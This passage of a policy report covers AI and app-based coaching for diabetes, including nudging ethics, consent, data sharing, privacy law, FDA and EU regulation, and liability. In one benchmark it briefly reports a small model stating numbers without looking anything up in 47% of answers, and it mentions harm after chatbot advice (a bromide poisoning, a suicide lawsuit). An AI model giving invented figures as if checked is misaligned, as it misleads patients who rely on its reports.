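Yeung had two objections to such techniques. The designer may be pursuing its own interests, and even a well-meant nudge can be disrespectful if it works by exploiting lapses in people's reasoning. Opaque algorithms make both problems harder to spot. *Persuasive Technology and computational manipulation* goes further, arguing that hypernudges undermine people's ability to choose because people can't tell they are being nudged.

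These objections partly apply to a walking prompt. Ruth can see the message and knows it is meant to get her to walk, but she can't see why it arrived at 12:10 or that the software chose its wording because she had responded to similar wording before.

Walking prompts have not shown the extreme power claimed for hypernudges. The HeartSteps suggestions added few steps and lost their effect within weeks, and in rural India the algorithm's messages worked no better than fixed ones. Yeung was writing mainly about Google and Facebook, which decide what billions of people see first. A coaching app's prompts compete with everything else on the phone and are easy to ignore, so they meet Tengland's requirement that a nudge be easy to resist.

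Developers also have little reason to hide their nudges. Loewenstein and colleagues (2015) found that telling people about the default options on end-of-life care forms barely changed the defaults' effect, although philosophers have suggested that nudges work best when people don't notice them. An app could therefore probably explain the timing of its prompts ("you usually walk after lunch") without making them much less effective.

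The concern is greater for LLM coaches because they can answer objections. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that LLMs changed people's political views 41% to 52% more in conversation than with a written message. Nobody knows whether the same holds for diet or exercise. If it does, an LLM coach could be much more useful than a prompt when it serves the patient's goals, but could do more harm if it serves a company's sales.

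### An on-off switch

According to Abusamaan and colleagues, Sweetch's users could switch notifications off but could not choose how many they received or when. If Ruth's app had the same restriction, she could have avoided messages while dispatching buses only by turning them all off, including the lunchtime one she found useful.

This restriction was a design choice, since HeartSteps and VALENTINE let participants pick the times when messages could arrive. The software learns less when users have that choice. If Ruth allows messages only at noon, the app can't detect that she is more likely to walk in the evening. That seems a small loss if it lets her decide when her phone may interrupt her.

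*Citizens Versus the Internet* describes a stronger form of control, "self-nudging", in which people set their own defaults and notifications to suit goals they have chosen. A patient might ask for one reminder after dinner on weekdays and none on Sundays. The software could still help by showing her that she never acts on the Thursday reminder.

According to *Making sense with numbers*, app developers commonly assume that people want to make healthy choices but are too lazy or unreflective to do so without outside support. Sweetch's software would probably treat a woman as unmotivated even if she had thought about it and preferred to spend her evenings with her grandchildren.

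### Whose goals?

Most programmes set their goals in advance. Sweetch used CDC targets, such as losing 5% of body weight, and in Medicare's ACCESS scheme the government sets the targets that determine what organisations earn. These goals are well supported by evidence, unlike some of the standards built into consumer gadgets. *Wearable Technologies for Healthy Ageing* warns that wearables can push older people towards preset standards that no independent body has tested and that may not suit their needs or values.

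Even a sound target can draw attention away from a patient's other concerns. El Kawkgi, Montori and Lipska argue that a narrow focus on glucose can burden patients with costs, side effects and daily chores while leaving their own goals unaddressed. With patients and clinicians, they developed QBSAfe, a set of 14 cards on quality of life, the burden of treatment, safety and avoiding future events. Before an appointment, the patient looks through the cards and picks one to three topics to raise, or ignores them all, according to Patient Revolution's *My life with diabetes conversation tool*. The cards show what a patient-led approach achieves without software.

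Kasia Lipska, an endocrinologist at Yale, and her colleagues tested the cards at a community health centre in Connecticut that serves mostly low-income patients. They randomly assigned 11 clinicians to use the cards or not and enrolled 155 of their patients with type 2 diabetes and an HbA1c above 8%. After six months, neither main outcome had clearly improved. HbA1c was 0.2 points lower with the cards after adjustment (95% confidence interval 0.9 lower to 0.5 higher). Patients with the cards scored 3.9 points lower on a scale of how much illness intrudes on daily life (10.4 lower to 2.6 higher).

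Patients and clinicians did talk more about the burden of treatment, and visits took no longer (about 22 minutes in both groups). Clinicians strongly agreed that they were satisfied with 62% of visits with the cards and 19% of visits without them, though they knew which group they were in. Newsroom America's *Yale Newsletter Highlights Diabetes Care Study* (2026) describes the results as positive, which is fair to say of the clinicians' experience but not of the patients' health.

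The cards can help a patient raise a problem, such as being unable to afford test strips, but they don't solve it. The trial included only 11 clinicians, so it could also have missed a worthwhile benefit. It found no sign that letting patients set the agenda worsens their glucose, which is the usual argument for fixed targets, but its confidence interval is too wide to rule out a modest rise.

Patients' priorities may also be closer to doctors' than critics of fixed targets suggest. In a survey of people with type 2 diabetes at two US health systems, 63% ranked blindness among the most important outcomes to avoid, and 60% ranked death. For medicines, 68% ranked the ability to lower glucose among the most important features, compared with 38% for avoiding stomach side effects. Lowering glucose is a means to what many patients want, and a programme can explain that link while still asking what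 each patient is willing to do to lower it.

### Which tasks people would give to AI

Martini, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence in Diabetes Self-Management*, asked 48 New Zealanders with diabetes about seven tasks. The last column shows their average preference on a scale from 1 (only a clinician) to 5 (only AI), where 3 means both equally.

| Task | Already used AI for it | Usefulness of AI (1 to 5) | Preference (1 to 5) |
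|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting and tracking data | 58% | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| Managing diet, exercise and lifestyle | 21% | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| Interpreting data | 50% | 4.4 | 3.3 |
| Taking medication correctly | 32% | 3.8 | 2.9 |
| Evaluating medical information | 23% | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| Seeking advice and deciding on treatment | 25% | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| Reflecting on personal goals and values | 9% | 2.6 | 2.5 |

Every average is within about half a point of "both equally", so people clearly preferred either a clinician or AI for only a few tasks. For treatment decisions, 17 people preferred a clinician and nine preferred AI, a difference that could be due to chance. The preference for clinicians was clearer for personal reflection, with 23 people preferring a clinician and nine preferring AI.

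Lifestyle is the task most relevant to automated coaching, and people leaned slightly towards AI for it. They also said their clinicians were least involved in this task. People whose clinicians were more involved in treatment decisions were less willing to hand those decisions to AI, so some of the enthusiasm for AI may come from people who have no one else to ask.

The survey is not conclusive evidence. Martini and colleagues collected responses in September 2023, before LLM health assistants were common, and counted glucose sensors and insulin pumps as AI. They recruited through diabetes groups and social media. Three-quarters of respondents were 45 or younger, but the median age was 58 in the Johns Hopkins trial, where nearly half of the app group would have preferred a human coach.

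### Agreeing to something that changes

Most privacy law relies on notice and consent, in which the company explains what it will do with the data and the user agrees. Yeung explains why this works badly. One study estimated that reading every online privacy policy a person meets would take 244 hours a year, or about 40 minutes a day. A notice detailed enough to be accurate is too long to read, and shortening it leaves out important information. The harm also builds up over many small disclosures that each look harmless when the person agrees to them.

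Consent is even harder when a system learns, because the company may not yet know how it will use the data. A coordinator explained the procedures and risks to volunteers in the Johns Hopkins trial, which is far more than people get when they tap "accept" in an app store. But the app's maker added meal logging by photograph during the trial, and an updated algorithm could draw new conclusions from data the volunteers were already supplying.

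The company holding the data can change too. Google acquired Fitbit in 2021, along with its existing users' records, and later required them to move to a Google account to keep using their devices. In 2023 the Austrian privacy group noyb complained to regulators in three European countries that Fitbit users could withdraw consent to the transfer of their data abroad only by deleting their accounts and losing years of records. Chatbot companies can also change their terms. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it would train its models on consumers' chats unless they opted out, and would keep the chats of those who allowed it for five years instead of 30 days.

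Companies would do better to ask patients for consent again when something important changes, such as a new owner, a new type of data or a switch from advising the patient to adjusting treatment. Asking about every update would only teach people to accept more quickly. Patients also need to be able to refuse a change and keep their existing service, an option companies rarely offer.

### Pressure to be monitored

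Consent to monitoring means less when refusing is expensive. American employers can vary what workers pay for health insurance by up to 30% of the cost of cover, depending on whether the workers complete a wellness programme's activities or meet its health targets. The average annual cost of cover for one person was $9,325 in 2025, according to the health research group KFF, so the difference can reach about $2,800, which is 9% of a $30,000 salary and 2% of a $150,000 one. Employers must offer another way to qualify to people who can't meet the standard for medical reasons, but not to people who simply don't want to share their data.

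Workers have sometimes resisted monitoring. West Virginia planned to charge public employees $25 a month more unless they earned points in Go365, a programme that used an app and fitness trackers. Teachers objected, and the state made the programme voluntary shortly before they went on strike in 2018 over pay and insurance costs.

Insurers offer rewards more often than penalties, but a discount for people who share data has the same effect on price as a surcharge for those who don't. *Trouble with autonomy in behavioral insurance* follows two customers of a policy that comes with an activity wristband. Both liked the reminders to move, and one, Anton, found that just knowing his watch would record a short night helped him go to bed on time. He no longer shares his data, but only because his new watch can't connect to the insurer's platform. The experiences of two satisfied customers don't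 show how people who felt pressured would respond, and anyone who objected strongly to the monitoring would probably have bought a different policy.

A doctor's recommendation is a milder form of pressure. ACCESS is voluntary, but an organisation whose payment depends on weight loss has a reason to keep urging a patient who is content with her weight. She can leave, but she may then also lose help with her blood pressure.

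### Where the data go

Each step of the monitoring loop can create another copy of the data. When Abusamaan and colleagues assigned someone to the app, an automated email gave Sweetch the person's name, email address, phone number, weight, body mass index and blood test result. The app then used the person's calendar and location, among other data. Calendars and location histories can reveal matters unrelated to diabetes, such as an appointment at a fertility clinic or visits to a place of worship.

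Monitoring data may pass to a cloud host, an analytics firm, an advertising network or an LLM provider. Blenner and colleagues (2016) found that 81% of 211 Android diabetes apps had no privacy policy. They also examined the data traffic of 65 apps and found that 79% of those with a policy and 76% of those without one shared information with third parties. Users could therefore infer very little about data sharing from whether an app had a policy. The study is old, and app stores have since tightened their rules.

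Removing names from patients' records only partly protects their privacy. Na and colleagues (2018) used machine learning on physical activity records from a US national survey, with identifying details removed, and matched about 95% of 4,720 adults to their own records from other days. To identify people this way, someone would need a second set of records with names attached, which a phone company, an employer or an insurer might have.

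### American and European law

In the United States, the main health privacy law, HIPAA, covers health insurers, most doctors and hospitals, and companies that handle data for them. HIPAA generally covers the 85.1 kg reading from Ruth's scale if her clinic supplies the app under contract, but not if she downloads the same app herself. It also generally doesn't cover what she types into a consumer chatbot.

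Other rules fill part of the gap. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that break their privacy promises, and its Health Breach Notification Rule requires many health apps not covered by HIPAA to tell users when someone obtains their data without their authorisation. Washington state's My Health My Data Act, in force since 2024, requires companies to get consent before collecting more health data than the service needs, and lets individuals sue.

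The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects health data whether a hospital, a watchmaker or a chatbot company holds it. A company may process health data only on specific grounds, such as explicit consent, and must make consent as easy to withdraw as to give. Consent does not count if refusing would put the person at a disadvantage, so employers can rarely rely on it. From 2029, a newer law, the European Health Data Space, will let approved researchers use health records, including data from wellness apps. People can opt out, and the law forbids using the data to set insurance premiums or target advertising.

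Enforcement has concentrated on advertising. The FTC accused GoodRx, a drug discount company, of sharing users' medicines and health conditions with Facebook and Google. GoodRx paid $1.5 million in 2023, a small expense at about 0.2% of its revenue the year before. In 2024 Sweden's regulator fined the pharmacy chain Apoteket 37 million kronor for sending customers' data to Meta through a tracking tool on its website. In August 2025 a California jury found that Meta had illegally collected data from users of Flo, a period-tracking app. GDPR fines can reach 4% of a company's worldwide turnover.

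Organisations that HIPAA covers have also notified people that online trackers may have shared their data. Kaiser Permanente, a large American insurer and hospital group, told 13.4 million people in 2024 that its websites and apps might have passed their information to Google, Microsoft and X. Insulet, which makes insulin pumps, notified about 29,000 customers in 2023 that a web page had revealed their use of its pump to marketing partners. Criminals are a separate threat. The 2024 attack on Change Healthcare, which processes medical claims, exposed the data of about 193 million people. A 2018 breach at the calorie-tracking app MyFitnessPal affected about 150 million accounts, though the intruders mainly took usernames, email addresses and scrambled passwords.

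Deleting a chatbot conversation may not remove it. In May 2025, during a copyright case brought by *The New York Times*, an American court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The requirement to keep new conversations ended that September. OpenAI promises to keep conversations in ChatGPT Health separate and not to train its main models on them. The FTC could act if the company broke these promises, but they wouldn't stop a court from demanding the data.

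### Keeping the data at home

Processing a patient's readings on their own device protects privacy because a company can't leak data it never receives. Many insulin pumps already work partly this way, running their dosing algorithm on the pump itself. LLM coaches are harder to run locally because the best models need far more computing power than a phone has.

Larger models that run on people's own hardware are catching up with those on company servers. In tests of *HiMe*, the agent that people can run themselves, the researchers replayed public wearable records and asked questions about them. Two downloadable models answered 91% correctly, compared with 94% for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and 76% for GPT-5-mini, which both run on company servers. The two downloadable models need a powerful home computer. A model small enough for most phones got every question wrong, and in 47% of its answers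 it stated a number without looking anything up. Nearly all the models did poorly in longer conversations. The best, a local one, completed five linked requests without an error only 44% of the time.

A small model can do much better on a single task. The smallest sleep-advice model that Tan and colleagues trained has 0.8 billion parameters, about half as many as the model that failed for *HiMe*. It outscored OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT Health on all of the study's measures. The same automated process produced both the training examples and the test cases, which probably favoured the small model.

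Health data can leave the home even when the monitoring software runs there. *HiMe* also works with 15 outside LLM providers, and a user who picks one sends it whatever data the agent needs to answer. It can deliver replies through WeChat or Telegram, so an answer about last night's heart rate may pass through another company's servers even when the analysis took place at home. Nine people without technical backgrounds used it for two months and rated it between 4.0 and 4.7 out of 5 on five qualities, but they had volunteered for a privacy-minded system and may not be typical.

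Keeping all data on the phone also makes it harder for staff to help patients. A nurse can't respond to Ruth's thirst and blurred vision if nothing leaves her phone. The app could keep her locations, calendar and sleep records on the phone and send the nurse only the two symptoms, her latest weight and a number to call. That would be enough for the nurse to book a blood test.

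## Who checks these systems before and after release?

In the United States, most coaching apps reach patients without regulatory review. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews software that calculates insulin doses or diagnoses disease, but not software that only encourages healthy habits, and it doesn't currently oversee consumer chatbots. European rules require outside review for more health software. Regulators in both places have difficulty overseeing products that keep changing after review.

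### Wellness products and medical devices

Under US law, software is not a medical device if it encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing, preventing or treating a disease, as Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) explains. However complex the algorithm, the FDA looks at the product's intended use, which it infers from the maker's claims and from the design.

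The agency also chooses not to enforce its rules for many low-risk products that might count as devices. A company can advertise that walking may help reduce the risk of type 2 diabetes and still be selling a wellness product, because doctors accept that link. The FDA takes a similar approach to apps that coach people with diabetes or high blood pressure on diet and exercise, and to symptom checklists that tell users when to see a doctor. Almost everything in Ruth's app could therefore go on sale without review, probably including the questions that revealed her thirst and blurred vision. The app's maker would need the FDA's authorisation before adding a feature that calculates insulin doses.

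### The dispute over Whoop's blood pressure readings

Whoop, which makes a fitness band, sold a feature that estimated the wearer's blood pressure each day and showed it on a green, yellow and orange gauge. The company argued that it was a wellness feature. In its *Warning Letter* (2025), the FDA replied that a blood pressure estimate is inherently tied to diagnosing high blood pressure, regardless of any disclaimers, and that people were using the feature to monitor their hypertension.

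The FDA also said that Whoop's blood pressure feature was not low risk. If a woman's true systolic pressure is 142 mmHg and her band shows 128, she may assume she is healthy. When her doctor's cuff then gives a high reading, the doctor may blame nerves at the clinic and leave her untreated. Whoop refused to switch the feature off, according to Bloomberg Law's *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025).

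In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance in a way that favoured Whoop. Cooley's *FDA Opens Aperture for Wearables in Latest General Wellness Guidance* (2026) summarises the conditions under which wearables that estimate blood pressure, oxygen saturation or glucose without piercing the skin can now count as wellness products. The maker must offer the estimates only for wellness and not as a substitute for an authorised device, and the product must not pose a safety risk. The FDA closed the Whoop case that June. Its *Closeout Letter* (2026) covers only the feature "as modified", so a later change could reopen the question.

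The new policy makes sense for a wearer who is curious about how sleep affects her blood pressure. It does little for the woman with the false reading of 128, who is unlikely to treat the number differently just because the company calls it wellness information. Under the guidance, makers should validate values that look like clinical readings, but the FDA doesn't check that evidence before sale. Glucose sensors with a filament under the skin still need authorisation.

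### Where an LLM coach falls

According to MedTech Dive, the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component by September 2026, but none used generative AI, the type that includes LLMs. LLM coaches are on the market without FDA authorisation because their makers limit them to wellness uses. In 2024 the sensor maker Dexcom added a generative AI feature that turns glucose readings into personalised wellness recommendations, and said the feature did not need to be submitted to the FDA.

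The exemption for software that supports clinical decisions applies only to tools for health professionals, so an LLM marketed to tell people with diabetes how to change their insulin would be a device. A general chatbot can answer the same question without review because its maker says it isn't for diagnosis or treatment. That is hard to reconcile with the Whoop letter, in which the FDA gave more weight to the product's design and actual use than to its disclaimers. Applied consistently, the letter's reasoning could cover a health chatbot that sorts emergencies from minor complaints.

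The FDA has begun to consider how it would review an LLM device. It published a discussion paper in August 2026 and received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Lenz, a device regulation specialist, explains in *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) that the agency would judge risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Independence would range from giving information, to telling someone what to do, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. A cardiovascular risk score would sit near the bottom of this scale and automated insulin delivery near the top.

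Under the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, testing would resemble a doctor's training. The software would first take benchmark tests of its knowledge and safety, and its maker would then confirm the results with real patient records, actors playing patients, or a trial. The second step matters because the answer format alone can decide whether a model passes, as the asthma cases showed. Lenz objects that the paper doesn't explain how a maker should set the pass mark for software whose answers vary. The FDA stresses that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, so none of this is binding yet.

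### TEMPO

The FDA already lets a few companies skip review before release. Under its TEMPO pilot, makers can supply unauthorised devices to organisations in ACCESS, Medicare's scheme for paying by results. According to the FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot Frequently Asked Questions*, clinicians must supervise the care, and the device must not have the potential for serious risk. The FDA expects to take up to about ten makers in each of four clinical areas. It may also waive its usual rules on informed consent and ethics review for research, but ACCESS organisations must still tell patients that a device is in the pilot and that the FDA will receive some of their data.

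In return, makers collect data on how patients fare, and the FDA expects them to apply for authorisation eventually. The pilot doesn't let them sell the device for the same purpose outside ACCESS. MedTech Dive reported that by August 2026 the FDA had chosen four companies, including Dexcom and Cadence, which makes a tool for managing high blood pressure.

Dexcom's entry shows how much a product's regulation depends on what the company claims. Its programme combines glucose and nutrition monitoring with AI insights, much like its wellness feature, but it also claims to help screen for diabetes and may claim to lower HbA1c in people with prediabetes, which are medical uses. The FDA's list of participants, *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026), states that the agency has not yet evaluated whether the devices work. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Staying on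 TEMPO*, the agency also has not specified how much evidence a company needs to join the pilot.

TEMPO is a reasonable way to find common faults, such as scales that won't connect or advice that patients ignore. It is less able to show whether a device improves health, because the FDA asks makers to propose performance goals rather than run a trial with a control group. Regression to the mean could therefore be mistaken for a benefit, unless Medicare's evaluators compare each device's results with those of the ACCESS control group.

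### "Better than today"

In November 2026 CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, published a roadmap for AI in medical care. Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Trump's roadmap to paying for medical AI* that the plan calls for a "better than today" standard of safety and effectiveness. CMS would begin with lower-risk uses and allow AI more autonomy if the evidence supports it. CMS also proposes paying by results for AI that manages chronic disease or coaches people on their habits, and wants to extend ACCESS to primary care.

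The argument for the standard is that delay also harms patients. Few people ask whether a busy clinic would pass the tests they want for software. In the small trial of the voice assistant for insulin, most people in usual care had not reached their glucose target when the trial ended. A regulator who demanded an assistant that never made a mistake would leave such patients with too little insulin, and nobody would record that as harm caused by regulation.

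The main difficulty is deciding what current care to compare an app with. The Sweetch app only matched human coaches in the Johns Hopkins trial, but it would probably beat having no coach, which is the situation of most people with prediabetes. The fair comparison depends on whether the app reaches people who had no coaching or replaces a service they were using. A health system could justify an app by comparing it with no coaching and then use it to cut coaches' jobs.

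An average improvement can also hide harm. Suppose that usual care misses ten emergencies a year among 1,000 patients and an AI system misses six, but a nurse would have caught four of those six. The system misses fewer emergencies overall, but those four patients are worse off because of it. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on whether a cheap fix, such as having a nurse check certain symptoms, could protect them. Software errors can also spread further than a careless doctor's mistakes, because a faulty update can reach every user overnight rather than one clinic's patients.

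Giving these systems more autonomy in stages is sensible, but the stages need to be long enough to reveal uncommon mistakes. In a Utah pilot, software from the start-up Doctronic renews prescriptions for common long-term drugs, and doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the software acts alone. Even if doctors found no mistakes in those 250, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, or 1,200 mistakes in 100,000 renewals. Jesse Ehrenfeld, a former president of the American Medical Association, argues that even refills sometimes need a doctor's judgement (Fierce Healthcare, *At CTA event, federal officials outline AI ambitions as clinicians debate risks*).

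### The European rules

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, in force for new products since May 2021, also excludes software meant only for lifestyle or well-being. For software with a medical purpose, outside review starts earlier than in the United States. A notified body, an independent government-approved organisation, must assess medical software in class IIa or higher, which normally includes software that supplies information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment. Systems that adjust insulin automatically are in class III, the highest. Ruth's walking prompts would probably need no review, but an alert system that told her nurse she might have diabetes probably would.

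Many older apps have not yet been through this process. Their makers certified them without outside review under the previous law. Makers that applied to a notified body in time can keep selling these apps until the end of 2028, unless they significantly change the design or purpose. This condition gives them a reason to delay improvements as well as risky changes.

The AI Act adds a second set of rules. An AI device that needs review by a notified body counts as "high-risk", so its maker must manage the quality of its training data, keep logs and provide for human oversight. These duties were due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them to 2 August 2028. In December 2025 the European Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most of these duties would not apply directly. Supporters want to spare makers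 two overlapping reviews. The argument against the move is that the device rules barely cover problems specific to AI, such as training data that leave out some groups of patients. Since August 2026 chatbots, including wellness coaches, have had to tell users that they are dealing with AI.

### What a trial proves about next year's version

Lalani and colleagues report that Sweetch's maker added meal logging and a library of videos and recipes to the app during the Johns Hopkins trial. The trial ran from October 2021 to December 2024, so its result is an average over several versions, and possibly none of them is still on sale.

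The trial can still be useful a year later. If the scale, the weekly goals and the prompts stay the same, a new recipe video is unlikely to undo the result. Replacing the prompting algorithm with an LLM could change the result, because the LLM could give kinds of advice that nobody in the trial received. A trial's result applies to an updated product only as far as the product keeps the parts that produced the benefit, and nobody knows which parts of Sweetch those were.

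For authorised devices, US law requires a new submission when a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since 2022, makers have also been able to get a "predetermined change control plan" approved in advance. The plan lists the changes they expect to make, how they will test each one and what results would stop its release. This suits a sensor algorithm that the maker retrains every year on new data, but a plan is harder to write for an LLM coach because, as Lenz points out, performance can drift without any deliberate change. The coach's maker may also rent the underlying model from another company, and Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI* (2026) notes that monitoring may have to cover that model too. One FDA proposal would let model developers file confidential technical details with the agency, but would not require them to.

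Companies could test each update themselves. Running the same 500 weighed meals through a photo model before every release would catch a shift in its portion estimates within hours. Checking whether patients still lose weight takes much longer. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 32% to 27%, a company would need to compare about 1,300 people on the old version with 1,300 on the new one for a year. Large companies have enough users to do this, but one that updates monthly would have released twelve more versions by the time it had the answer. Regulators will have to rely on faster measures, such as weight after three months, even though these predict the final result imperfectly.

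### Monitoring after release

After learning that their product may have caused a death or serious injury, US device makers have 30 days to report it to the FDA, or five working days if urgent action is needed. They must also report malfunctions that could cause such harm if they happened again. Hospitals must report too, but individual doctors and patients report voluntarily. In the EU, makers generally have 15 days to report a serious incident, but ten for a death and two for a serious threat to public health. Makers of class IIa devices must also update a safety report at least every two years, and makers of higher-risk devices at least every year.

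For low-risk wellness products, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce many of these duties. When a man poisoned himself with bromide after consulting ChatGPT, OpenAI didn't have to report it to the FDA as a device injury, and the case became known because his doctors wrote it up. This is the largest gap in the US system, since nobody has to count the harms from the same products that skip review before release.

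The FDA is considering less demanding review of generative AI devices before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz writes that the agency has long allowed for this approach in principle but has been reluctant to use it. The approach would work for frequent harms that show up quickly, such as low glucose, but would work badly for a heart attack three years after a programme stopped a protective drug, because neither the patient nor the company is likely to connect the two.

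### Who is liable for an injury

An injured American patient can sue a clinician for negligence or a manufacturer for a defective product. The claim against the manufacturer depends partly on how the FDA reviewed the device. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court barred most state-law claims over the safety of devices that had passed the FDA's most demanding review. Manufacturers have much less protection from lawsuits over devices that the FDA cleared because they resemble an existing product, and this rule gives no protection to makers of unreviewed wellness apps.

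It is less clear whether a chatbot's advice is a "product". In 2025 a federal judge let product liability claims proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI over a teenager's suicide, but the parties settled before the question went to trial. Patients will also struggle to show that the software's answer caused their injury if they left out a symptom or nobody saved the conversation.

When a clinician supervises the software, the clinician and the maker may both be at fault. If Ruth's app had flagged her symptoms and the nurse had ignored the alert, Ruth would have a claim against the nurse or the clinic. If the app had failed to send the alert, her claim would be against the maker, or against the clinic for choosing the app. Provider groups have asked the FDA to hold developers responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, arguing that makers are best placed to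 evaluate them, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*.

*Docs' AI risk* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that researchers who tested legal scenarios on mock juries found that overruling an AI could put a doctor at greater risk of losing a malpractice case. Clinicians already tend to accept wrong suggestions, and fear of a lawsuit would make them do so more often. Hybrid programmes and TEMPO both rely on clinicians being willing to disagree with the software, and this fear would weaken that safeguard.

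The EU's new Product Liability Directive will give European patients a clearer route to compensation. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. The maker is liable for defects that its updates introduce, and for failing to supply updates needed for safety while the product is under its control. A court can order the company to disclose evidence. It can also presume a defect if the technology makes a defect excessively difficult to prove and the patient shows that one is likely. National law still governs claims against doctors, and the Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.
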